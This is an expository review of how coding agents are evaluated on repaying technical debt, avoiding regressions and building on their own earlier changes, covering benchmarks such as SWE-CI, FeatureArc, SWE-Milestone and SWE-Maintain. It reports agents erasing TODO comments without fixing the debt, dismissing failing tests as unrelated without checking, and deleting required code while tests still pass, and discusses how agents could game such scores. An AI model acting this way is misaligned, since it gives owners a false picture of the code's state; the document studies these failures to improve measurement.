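| Deleted an obsolete comment | 15 | 13 |
| Lost the comment while deleting code | 12 | 0 |
| Erased the comment but left the debt | 8 | 0 |
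| Left the comment in place | 40 | 55 |
| **Raw removal rate** | 60% | 45% |
| **Verified repayment** | 29% | 38% |

Agent A removed more TODO comments than Agent B, but it repaired only 25 of the 85 real debts (29%), while Agent B repaired 32 (38%). Agent A isn't unusually careless, since 25 of its 60 removals (42%) were real repairs, the same share that Maipradit and colleagues found among human developers.

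The eight erased comments deserve a penalty. The shortcut is still in the billing code, but the next programmer to add weekend hires will have no warning about it, so the program is in a worse state than if the agent had done nothing. If $L$ is the number of real debts at the start, $R$ the number repaired and $E$ the number erased, a simple score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - wE}{L}$$

where $w$ is the size of the penalty. With $w = 1$, Agent A drops to $(25 - 8)/85$, or 20%, and Agent B stays at 38%.

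The penalty also affects how sure an agent should be before it deletes a comment. Suppose an agent has attempted a repair and thinks the repair has a probability $p$ of being right. Deleting the comment earns one point if the repair works and loses $w$ points if it doesn't, so deletion raises the agent's score on average only when $p > w/(1+w)$. With no penalty, the agent should delete every comment it can find. With $w = 1$ it needs to be more than 50% sure, and with $w = 3$ more than 75%. A designer who thinks a lost warning is worse than a missed repair should set $w$ above 1.

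For this to work, the designer has to sort the comments before the test begins and set aside those that are obsolete, on hold or too vague to check. The obsolete and on-hold comments can each have a separate score, and the right answer for an on-hold comment is to leave it alone. Each real debt then needs a hidden check like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. An agent gets credit only if that check passes, the comment is gone and nothing that worked before has broken.

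The last condition matters because repairs can introduce bugs. Yoshimoto and colleagues describe a method in the database library Hibernate with a comment about its "wierd implementation". A developer rewrote the method and removed the comment without adding a test, and the new version had a bug.

Writing the hidden checks takes most of the effort. SWE-bench could reuse the tests from human fixes, but TODO removals seldom include tests. Yoshimoto and colleagues examined 5,175 removals in eight Java projects and found that only 3.4% added tests aimed at the debt. Requests for better structure are even harder to check because the program should behave the same before and after the repair, so they need structural checks like those Zhu and colleagues wrote for their C++ projects.

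A project's existing tests can't reliably show whether removing a TODO repaid the debt. Yoshimoto and colleagues put a print statement in place of each SATD comment, or in the code it referred to, and found that the project's tests ran about 61% of these statements. In the other 39% of cases, an agent could delete the code together with its TODO and no test would fail. Even when a test does run the code, it may not check the behavior that the comment describes. For example, the shop's test for a three-hour hire runs past the "add 24" line without checking it.

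The 12 comments that Agent A removed by deleting the code around them are hard to score. If the shop no longer needed that code, deleting it was good maintenance and removed the debt. If customers still needed it, the agent broke something, and the tests for existing behavior should catch that. It seems fairest to give these removals neither credit nor penalty, unless the hidden check shows that deletion was the right repair. They should still count in the total of 85. Excluding them would raise Agent A's score from 29% to 34%, and an agent could then improve its score by deleting whatever it found hard to fix.

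The score counts all debts equally, though some take much more work to repay than others. In Zampetti and colleagues' data, 44% of the removals that changed a method rewrote more than half of it, while others added a single check for a missing value. An agent could score well by picking the easy ones. It would help to weight each debt by how long a skilled programmer would need to repay it, and to report results for small and large repairs separately.

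### Debt that nobody wrote down

A perfect score on this rule would cover only the debt that somebody admitted in a comment, and developers often record debt elsewhere or not at all. *Beyond the Code* (Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) studied issues that developers of five projects had labeled as technical debt and later closed. Of the 167 issues that could be traced to particular code changes, a detection tool found a matching comment among the deleted lines for only 48, or 29%. That share may be too high, because one of the matches printed in the paper is a set of instructions to users about moving their projects before an update, which admits no debt.

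The debt in those issues was recorded, but *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes debt that agents add without anyone noticing. An agent writes a new function that does the same job as an existing one, with code different enough that the two don't look like copies. Reviewers react positively or neutrally, and the duplicate is merged. A developer who later finds a bug in the original may fix it there and miss the copy. There is no TODO to remove, because neither the agent nor the reviewer identified a problem.

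Some developers leave notes about code that AI wrote. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects and found 6,540 different comments that mentioned AI tools. In 81 of these, developers also admitted technical debt. In 34 of the 81, they had accepted AI-generated code but were unsure of it and wanted to check it later. In another 22, they blamed the AI for a definite problem, as in "Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT". In 19, they credited AI with helping to reduce debt, and in the other six its role was unclear.

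This is a small sample of people who chose to mention the tool, so it can't show how often AI causes debt, but it does show how much the comments depend on a person reading the code. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and admitted in a comment to having "no clue" what part of it did. That is poor practice, but the comment warns the next reader. If an agent writes and merges thousands of lines that nobody reads, any warning has to come from the agent.

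A test that scores agents on how many TODOs are in the code at the end could discourage them from admitting shortcuts, because an agent that marks a shortcut with a TODO scores worse than one that takes the same shortcut and leaves no comment. The rule above avoids this by scoring only the comments that were there at the start. New comments should not lower the score, and the test has to measure new debt in other ways, such as structural checks or the difficulty of later tasks.

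Designers can also test agents on unmarked debt by removing the TODO comments from the program for some of them. The shortcuts and the hidden checks stay the same, and both groups receive only the instruction to clean up the billing code. If agents repair 70% of the debts with the comments and 20% without them, most of their success comes from following notes. That would be a serious limitation for agents that maintain their own code, which will contain only the notes that they or their predecessors left.

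## Regressions and how their rate is counted

A regression breaks something that already worked, so it does damage immediately, whereas technical debt can stay in a program for years before it causes problems. Programmers usually discover a regression when a test that used to pass starts to fail.

A test can fail for other reasons, though. Suppose the bicycle shop asks an agent to take 10% off weekend hires. The agent edits the billing code, and four tests fail:

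| Test | Before the change | After the change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's five-hour hire on Tuesday costs €18 | Passed | Bill is €20 | Regression: the agent overwrote the members' discount |
| Saturday 10:00 to 13:00 costs €12 | Passed | Bill is €10.80 | Intended change: the test has the old price |
| Friday 22:00 to Saturday 02:00 costs €15.20 | Failed | Bill is €16 | Unfinished task: the agent looked only at the day the hire began |
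| The card-payment company's test server confirms a payment | Passed | No reply | Flaky test: the server was slow |

The Friday-night test came with the new request and has never passed, so its failure is not a regression. The member's bill and the Saturday bill are harder to tell apart, because both tests passed before and fail now. Only the shop's request shows that €20 is wrong and €10.80 is right. SWE-bench avoids this problem by checking only tests that also pass after the human fix, which excludes any test the fix made obsolete. This method requires an existing human solution to the same task.

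A flaky test is one that can pass or fail on the same code. Rerunning it usually shows whether a failure was random, but a long benchmark that skips this step will count some random failures as regressions caused by the agent. If a project has one test that fails at random in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 rounds of changes is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%.

Coding agents often fail to check whether they caused a test failure. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents each build 73 software features in stages. In 367 stages, the agent's last test run ended in a failure. The agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of these stages, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

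### What to divide by

One agent can have several different regression rates. Suppose it makes 20 changes to each of 100 projects, and each project has 500 tests. Of the 2,000 changes, 40 break tests, five each, and no two break the same test. These 40 changes are spread across 24 projects.

- The rate per change is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%.
- The rate per test is 200 out of 50,000, or 0.4%.
- The rate per sequence is 24 out of 100, or 24%. The zero-regression rate, which is the share of sequences with no breakage at all, is the other 76%.

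(Each broken test counts once here, although it will keep failing as an inherited test failure until someone repairs the code.)

A reviewer who wants to know how many regressions to expect from the next pull request needs the rate per change. Someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised for a month may care more about the rate per sequence, but that rate rises with the number of changes and is hard to interpret unless that number is also reported. The rate per test is the easiest to lower artificially, since adding 500 trivial tests to each project would halve it.

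Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters with real agents. Each of their 730 runs ends with hidden tests of the complete new feature and of the program's older behavior. They report three rates:

| Rate | Runs included | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Runs whose finished feature worked | The program's older behavior |
| 7.3% | Runs that passed the new-feature tests at every stage | The new feature, when tested as a whole |
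| 11.1% | All runs | The program's older behavior |

Wang and colleagues conclude that regression is uncommon, which is fair for runs in which the agent got the new feature right. Their percentages imply that about 7 of those 215 runs (3.3%) broke older behavior, compared with about 74 of the 515 runs (14%) in which the feature did not work. In some of those 74, a single mistake may have caused both failures, because in languages such as Go and Rust one missing name can stop a whole group of tests from compiling. Even so, a project's owner would have to deal with all 81 broken programs, so the 3.3% rate understates the problem.

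Counting all runs, the regression rates for individual agents range from 5.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 20.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also completed the second-largest share of features, so an agent can be good at adding features and still often break existing ones. However, it ran in different software from the other nine agents, and the highest and lowest rates represent only 15 and 4 tasks.

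### How SWE-CI works

SWE-CI, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, reports regressions per sequence. To build it, they searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars, unit tests and a permissive license. This left 4,923 projects. They then looked in each project's history for stretches where its dependencies stayed the same, so that one environment could run the code from both the start and the end of the stretch.

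The benchmark leaves out stretches of project history with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, those that could not be made to run, and those in which the number of passing tests differed by fewer than five between the start and the end. Its 100 tasks were chosen from the 137 stretches that remained, with preference for those that covered the most time and commits. The tasks come from 68 projects and cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits of human work.

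The agents do not retrace those commits. They start with the code from the beginning of the stretch and try to pass the tests that the project had at the end. Each round goes like this:

1. The benchmark software runs the target tests and lists the ones that do not pass.
2. An agent called the Architect reads those tests and the code, works out why they fail, and writes a document with one to five urgent requirements. The document describes the behavior the code should have and leaves the implementation open.
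3. Another agent, the Programmer, reads the document and edits the code.
4. The software runs the tests again, and the next round starts from the edited code.

A task lasts up to 20 rounds. Both agents may read the tests, unlike SWE-bench's hidden tests, but neither may change or run them.

The ban on running tests makes the regression results hard to apply to ordinary work. A programmer who overwrites the members' discount will normally see a test fail within minutes and repair the code before anyone else sees it. In SWE-CI the agents learn of the failure only after the round, and the sequence counts as having a regression even if they fix it in the next one. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model's untested edits break something, and that rate is bound to be higher than the rate at which broken code would reach customers.

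### Normalized change and EvoScore

The main score in SWE-CI begins with a count of passing tests. Let $s$ be the number of target tests that pass on the starting code, $t$ the number that pass on the human code at the end of the stretch, and $x$ the number that pass on the agent's current code. The normalized change is

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x - s}{t - s} & \text{if } x \ge s \\[2ex] \dfrac{x - s}{s} & \text{if } x < s \end{cases}$$

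Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass on the human code. If an agent raises the number to 130, its score is 30/50, or 0.6. If the number falls to 90, the score is −10/100, or −0.1. A score of 1 means the agent closed the whole gap, and −1 means it broke every test that passed at the start.

The two denominators keep every score between −1 and 1, but they also make damage look small in a project with many tests. If 1,000 tests pass at the start and 1,005 at the target, an agent that leaves only 990 passing scores −0.01, even if the program no longer sends out bills. Another agent that breaks nothing and gets one new test to pass scores 0.2.

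EvoScore combines the scores $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$ from $N$ rounds into one weighted average:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, every round counts equally. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to later rounds, on the theory that an agent with badly built code will struggle more as the work goes on. If one agent scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their EvoScores with $\gamma = 1$ are 0.37 and 0.40, so the second agent ranks higher. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 2, 4 and 8. The first agent's EvoScore is then $(0.4 + 2.0 + 3.2)/14$, or 0.40, and the second's is $(1.0 + 1.6 + 2.4)/14$, or 0.36, so the first ranks higher. The order changes at a $\gamma$ of about 1.3.

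No fact about software determines which value of $\gamma$ is right. Chen and colleagues found that as $\gamma$ increased, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models moved up the ranking, Kimi and GLM models moved down, and Claude, Qwen and Doubao models barely moved. A published ranking should at least report results for more than one value.

Neither formula measures regression, because $x$ is a net count. An agent that gets 40 new tests to pass and breaks 10 old ones ends with 130 passing tests and scores 0.6, and so does an agent that gets 30 new tests to pass and breaks none. The shop's customers would notice the difference, because the 10 broken tests cover features they already use.

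### From a sequence to a single round

The zero-regression rate fills that gap. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of tasks in which no regression occurs at any point. Most models scored below 0.25, so they caused regressions in more than three quarters of tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, scored above 0.5. The often-quoted rate of 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with these results, but the paper's text doesn't state it, because individual results appear only in a chart. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and FeatureArc is a better guide to current models.

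These rates sound terrible partly because each covers so many rounds. If a task has $k$ rounds and each has the same independent chance $p$ of causing a regression, the zero-regression rate is $z = (1-p)^k$, which gives

$$p = 1 - z^{1/k}$$

Over 20 rounds, a zero-regression rate of 0.76 implies a 1.4% chance of breaking something in each round, and a rate of 0.25 implies a 6.7% chance. Even at 1.4%, an agent is more likely than not to have broken something after 51 rounds.

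The number of rounds is the weakest part of this conversion. Twenty is only the maximum, and an agent can finish sooner by passing all the target tests. If a strong model finished its tasks in five rounds on average, a rate of 0.76 would imply about a 5.3% chance of a regression per round, not much better than the 6.7% for a weak model that used all 20. The strong model would be doing more work in each round, so a higher risk per round needn't mean that it is more careless. Dividing by requirements completed or lines changed would be fairer than dividing by rounds.

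Independence is doubtful too. If an agent's own edits make the code harder to change, the risk grows from round to round, and a constant $p$ understates it late in a long run. Projects also differ in risk. A zero-regression rate of 0.76 could come from 100 equally risky projects, or from 75 in which the agent never breaks anything and 25 in which it has a 15% chance of causing a regression each round. After 100 rounds, the zero-regression rate would be about 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. To let readers tell these cases apart, a benchmark has to publish the round and project of each regression.

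### The limits of a fixed target

SWE-CI's rounds are also less like successive maintenance than the 233 days suggest. The target is fixed from the start, and each requirements document describes part of the remaining gap, so the agent in effect gets one large task in slices. Nobody changes the target partway through or adds a request, such as weekend hires, that an earlier shortcut has made difficult. An agent's bad design can cause it problems on the way to the target, but a design that only just reaches the target is not tested with further requests.

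The target tests may also demand more than the project needed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a review of flaws in coding benchmarks, explains that tests from pull requests can be too strict because programmers write them to check one particular change. A different but equally good solution may fail them. Overly strict target tests affect the normalized change more than the zero-regression rate, since a test has to pass before an agent can break it. An agent that sensibly restructured a module could still be counted as causing a regression if an old test relied on the module's internal layout.

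When the same model serves as both Architect and Programmer, it is hard to tell which role caused a regression. If the Programmer breaks the members' discount, it may have been careless, or the Architect may have written a requirement that ignored members. The Architect also chooses the order of the work and is instructed to favor changes that will make the most tests pass. Such broad changes are probably riskier than small ones. Giving every Programmer the same Architect would make the scores easier to interpret, but the combined result is still the relevant one for anyone who intends to use one model for both jobs.

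### How often people break things

A regression rate of 5% or 20% is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. The best-known human figures come from *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), which examined incorrect bug fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users, according to the summary in *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022). In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never touched the files before. A coding agent that starts each task with no memory of the project is similarly unfamiliar with the files, though it can read far more of the code before editing.

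This range counts both fixes that introduce a new bug and fixes that fail to remove the old one as incorrect, so it is an upper limit on regressions among the fixes studied. Gu, Barr and colleagues, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, also counted both kinds and found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in the Java projects Ant and AspectJ and the JavaScript engine Rhino. This figure can't be ranked against Yin and colleagues' because it is a share of bugs, while theirs is a share of fixes.

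The closest figure to a rate of regressions per human change comes from the Firefox browser, whose bug tracker links pull requests to bugs later traced to them. *RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper about testing user interfaces, counts 11,910 pull requests that introduced bugs, or 12.2% of all changes. The true share must be higher, because some bugs go unnoticed and others are never linked to the change that caused them.

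This 12.2% is about nine times SWE-CI's 1.4% per round, but the two rates count mostly different faults, so the gap doesn't show that agents are more careful than Firefox's developers. Firefox's changes go through automated tests and code review before they enter the main code, and users, testers or developers usually find the resulting bugs in later versions. The 12.2% therefore consists mostly of bugs that the tests missed, while SWE-CI counts only breakages that its tests catch. The Firefox figure also includes faults in new features, which aren't regressions.

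A fair comparison with human developers would run SWE-CI's target tests on each human commit between the start and end of a stretch and compute the developers' zero-regression rate. Developers could run tests before committing but the agents could not, so the comparison would also need to let the agents run them.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

Companies usually track reverts, a cruder measure than either of these rates. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier change that caused trouble. A rising share of reverts would suggest that more bad code is getting in.

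*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. From early 2025 to April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

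This is good evidence that the company did not start shipping obviously broken code, but the choice of denominator matters again. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times what they would have been without AI, and pull requests per developer were 1.8 times. A developer who used to make one revert in every 100 pull requests would now make 1.4 in 180. The share of pull requests that are reverts drops from 1% to 0.8%, but the company has 40% more reverts to deal with.

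A revert also requires someone to notice the problem, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Developers may also prefer to fix a bad change rather than revert it, now that an agent can write the fix quickly. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, much faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bug fixes addressed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, though the researchers could match pull requests only by repository, not by file.

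He and colleagues take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out harm that builds more slowly. That seems right, because the revert share can stay flat even when there are many regressions that nobody has traced to their source.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Experienced maintainers can find some of what tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The maintainers weren't told who had written each one. For every rejection they gave a main reason: the patch did not do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor.

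The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

Many of the rejections were about style or an incomplete solution, so the rejected half is not a regression rate. But some patches were rejected for breaking other code, which confirms that a patch can pass every pass-to-pass test and still cause a regression. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of patches rejected is probably lower now.

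The maintainers may have missed regressions too. METR used old versions of the projects, for which continuous integration no longer worked, so the maintainers had to find any broken code by reading the patch.

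## What happens when agents build on their own earlier changes

Suppose an agent has handled eight requests from the bicycle shop and fails the ninth, a discount on weekend hires. The discount may be hard to add no matter who wrote the rest of the program. The agent's earlier code may be correct but awkward, with the price list copied into five places that all have to change. Or the agent may have got an earlier request wrong. If the program still charges €8 for a 50-hour hire, the discounted bill will be wrong even if the agent writes the discount correctly.

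These explanations call for different remedies: a more capable agent, cleaner code, or better checks after each request. One run through the requests can't tell them apart, because it shows only that the ninth one failed. To find out, a researcher can give the agent the same request twice, once on the code it has built up itself and once on the code that human programmers had at that point. In the notation used earlier, the agent applies $r_i$ to both $a_{i-1}$ and $h_{i-1}$. Over many such pairs, the difficulty of the requests cancels out, and the difference in success rates measures what the agent's own history costs it:

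$$\Delta = \text{success rate on } a_{i-1} \;-\; \text{success rate on } h_{i-1}$$

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time on human-written code and 40% of the time on its own, its success rate is 6 percentage points lower when it builds on its own work.

### From 80% to 38%

Deng and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for SWE-Milestone, which they first presented as *EvoClaw*. They grouped commits from seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, coherent pieces of work that average 570 changed lines. The agent gets a written specification for each milestone, edits the code and submits it. Submitting a milestone unlocks the ones that depend on it, even if the work is faulty.

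The researchers tested 12 models in four agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Scores were above 80% when each milestone started from the correct code, but fell to at most 38% when agents built on their own work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

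Part of the drop comes from the way the score works. Let $N$ be the number of new tests for a milestone, $F$ the number of those that the agent gets to pass, and $B$ the number of older tests that now fail. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{F+1}{F+B+1}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either number is low. Suppose a milestone has two new tests, and an earlier mistake has left 20 old tests failing. An agent that does the new work perfectly has a recall of 100%, but its precision is 3/23, or 13%, and its score is only 23%. Old failures appear to count again at every later milestone, so one bad edit can pull down a long run of scores.

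That fits what Deng and colleagues saw, where agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate through the sequence while precision leveled off. The researchers also tracked each broken test until an agent fixed it or the run ended. For Claude Opus 4.6, failures left over from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the total. A second model reviewed the causes and attributed about 57% of the failures to faulty logic in the right place, and the rest to missing pieces or needless edits.

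The strictest measure is the share of milestones that pass every test, and no agent got above 13.4% on it. (The summary for general readers on the *EvoClaw* page calls this 13% of projects, which is a mistake.)

SWE-Milestone therefore shows that history matters a great deal, but not which part of it lowers scores. The score combines the effects of tests that already fail and code that is hard to extend. The code isn't the only difference between the two settings, because in the continuous one the agent works through a single long session and has to summarize its own memory whenever it runs out of room. This can hurt, but it can also help. Midway through the sequence, agents needed about 17% fewer steps than when they started the same milestones afresh. The 80% is also partly a result of the design, because annotators revised the specifications over several rounds until strong agents typically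 scored 80% to 90% on separate milestones.

Some of the harm may not show up in tests. In the command shell nushell, one milestone required an error message for a misplaced `break` command. The agent switched off that error almost everywhere and deleted a function that the specification required. All the tests passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced `break`. A later change that needed the deleted function would have been harder to make.

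Long sequences of changes are still difficult for agents in newer benchmarks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 chains of 5 to 15 dependent steps, each of them several hours' work. The best of nine frontier models solved 18.5%, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. In *ViBench 2.0* (2026), from the software-building platform Replit, agents build 17 web products through 241 feature requests, and only the finished products are graded. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of attempts. A low failure rate per plan is enough to produce a gap this large. Each product has 32 test plans on average, so if each plan failed independently 2% of the time, only 52% of products would work completely. Progress has also been fast, with one model family's success rate rising from 3% to 53% over three releases.

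### CodeThread: one task on two versions of the code

*CodeThread* is a method for isolating the effect of who wrote the code. It comes from *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and turns an ordinary benchmark task into two linked ones:

1. The researchers delete the contents of the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and inputs.
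2. An AI model writes instructions for restoring them, and the agent follows these instructions.
3. The researchers keep the result only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue.
4. The agent then tries to resolve that issue twice, once on its own version and once on the human version.

For the bicycle shop, this would mean emptying the `bill` function, having an agent rewrite it, and then asking an agent to add weekend hires to both the rewritten program and the original.

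Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the tasks where all four models could be compared, success rates were lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, higher in three and unchanged in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

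Some individual results mean little because they come from so few tasks. GPT-5 dropped 12.5 points on FeatBench, but that comparison has only 16 tasks, so the drop is two tasks. The totals are more reliable. Adding up the counts in the paper's appendix for every model and benchmark gives a success rate of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. The average drop was larger for refactoring (8 points) than for bug fixes (4 points).

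To find the cause, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The agent succeeded only on the human version in 292 cases and only on the agent version in 162. Each test ran once, so many of these cases must be due to chance, but chance alone would have split them about evenly.

Differences in the starting code on the usual metrics didn't predict which of the two versions would win. The researchers tested cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalizes nested code, the volume of symbols and the number of lines. The odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no association.

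The clearest warning sign in the code was a change in how a function checked its inputs or handled errors. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the shop's `bill` function raises an error if a hire ends before it starts, and an agent might rewrite it to return a bill of zero instead. If the tests don't include such a hire, the rewritten function will still pass, but a later feature that relies on the error will fail.

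Code like this behaves differently from the original in a way that no test caught. It isn't necessarily hard to change, so "less maintainable" is a slightly misleading name for the problem. A judge model examined 262 failures and traced 54 of them to these differences. That is equivalent to about two fifths of the net loss of 130 tasks, but nearly three quarters of the failures examined had no connection with the differences the judge was checking.

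The instructions for restoring a function describe the original step by step, which leaves the agent little room to choose a bad design. The drop might therefore be larger than five points when agents write code freely. But the models may have seen these well-known projects in training, and a partly remembered human fix will fit the human code better than the agent's code, which could exaggerate the drop.

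### SWE-Maintain: two histories for the same task

SWE-Maintain lets an agent's own changes build up over three tasks. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled its 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three real changes in their original order, each with hidden tests. The median change is 17 lines in one file.

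Before any agent started work, the researchers checked each episode by applying the developers' three patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that task and all earlier tasks. They excluded tests for behavior that a later patch deliberately changed, and kept the episode only if all the others passed. This prevents failures like the one in the Saturday price example, where a test failed only because the shop had decided to charge less. If an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the cause is therefore something the agent did or failed to do.

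The agent then does the second and third tasks in two settings. In Developer-History, it starts from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks. In Agent-History, it starts from its own. Every task begins in a fresh session, so unlike in SWE-Milestone, only the code carries over. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. This gave 1,996 pairs of results. The first task served as a check on random variation, because both settings start from identical code. Agent-History scored 1.8 points higher on that task.

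On later tasks, agents did worse on their own code in all ten combinations of system and model. The average cost was 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.2. These are the averages over the ten combinations:

| Task | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 39.1% | 35.1% | −4.0 points |
| Third | 52.1% | 44.9% | −7.2 points |

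The table shows that the disadvantage to agents of building on their own earlier changes nearly doubled from the second task to the third. Without the pairing, the agents' own runs would make it look as though they had improved, because the third tasks happened to be easier.

Building on their own code lowered agents' success rate much more when success also required passing every earlier test. Under that requirement, agents succeeded on 33.6% of tasks when starting from the developers' code and 19.6% when starting from their own, a difference of 14.0 points. The paper's figures imply that about 43% of runs passed every test through the first task, 21% through the second and 15% through the third.

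Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code already failed any earlier tests. They call such failures "inherited test failures."

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
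| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

(Success in this table means passing the tests for the new task and all earlier ones. Differences are in percentage points.)

About two thirds of the starting states had inherited failures, which agents almost never repaired. In the states without inherited failures, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code (last row; confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave for later agents is mainly failing tests, and that agents' code that passes its tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

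### How one wrong line led to another

One of their examples comes from python-unidiff, a library that reads diffs, which are texts listing the lines that a change adds and removes. The first task asks for `from_string`, a helper that reads a diff from a piece of text instead of a file. The developer and the agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each solved it with essentially one line:

```python
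return cls(StringIO(data))       # developer
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent
```

`StringIO` makes a piece of text behave like an open file, so the library can read it line by line with the line breaks intact. `splitlines` returns a list of lines without the line breaks. The agent couldn't see the hidden tests, and it submitted work that failed them.

The second task is to make the library's main constructor accept text directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developer's code. When it started from its own code, it left the helper broken, reused the helper's `splitlines` in the constructor, and failed.

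This was an ordinary bug, which spread because the agent took the existing code as a model. It is hardly technical debt in the usual sense, since the agent's line is as short and readable as the developer's and anyone who knew about the problem could fix it in seconds. A single visible test that read a real diff from text would probably have exposed the bug during the first task.

### Is the cost really in the failing tests?

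Two results support Pan and colleagues' conclusion. First, pairs with inherited failures make up 68% of the total but account for about 92% of the loss on new tasks. Second, if agent-written code were harder to work with, agents should have used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to change it. On the 325 tasks that they solved in both settings, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

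The term "inherited failures" is less apt, because it suggests that agents broke things that used to work. For the second task, it only means that the agent failed the tests for the first, which happened 57% of the time. Across both later tasks, 28% of the failures followed a task for which the agent had produced no valid change. If that was the first task, the "agent's history" was the developers' original code with a feature missing.

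An unfinished task can make the next one harder even if the agent wrote no bad code. Of the 200 later tasks, 145 extend, change or depend on something from an earlier task. For example, an agent that failed to add weekend hires has to add them before it can discount them, though the second request doesn't include that work. In such cases, the 7.6-point loss on new tasks partly reflects the extra work. Naming mismatches may also contribute, since 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or functions with the wrong inputs. But they can't explain the whole loss, because agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task when Pan and colleagues counted only failures where the code ran and gave the wrong result.

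Agents also broke working behavior. The Developer-History runs show this best because their starting code passed every earlier test. Agents solved about 45.6% of the new tasks in these runs, but solved only 33.6% with all the earlier tests still passing, so roughly a quarter of their successful changes broke something from an earlier task. In FeatureArc, where agents could run tests as they worked, only 3.3% of the successful runs broke older behavior.

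The hidden tests are probably one reason for the difference. As in SWE-CI, the agents couldn't run the tests used to judge whether earlier work still counted, though here they could run any others they found or wrote. They left 98% of inherited failures unrepaired, but nobody had told them that anything was failing. Pan and colleagues sensibly recommend running all earlier tests after every change, but their experiment didn't include agents that could do so, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap would remain.

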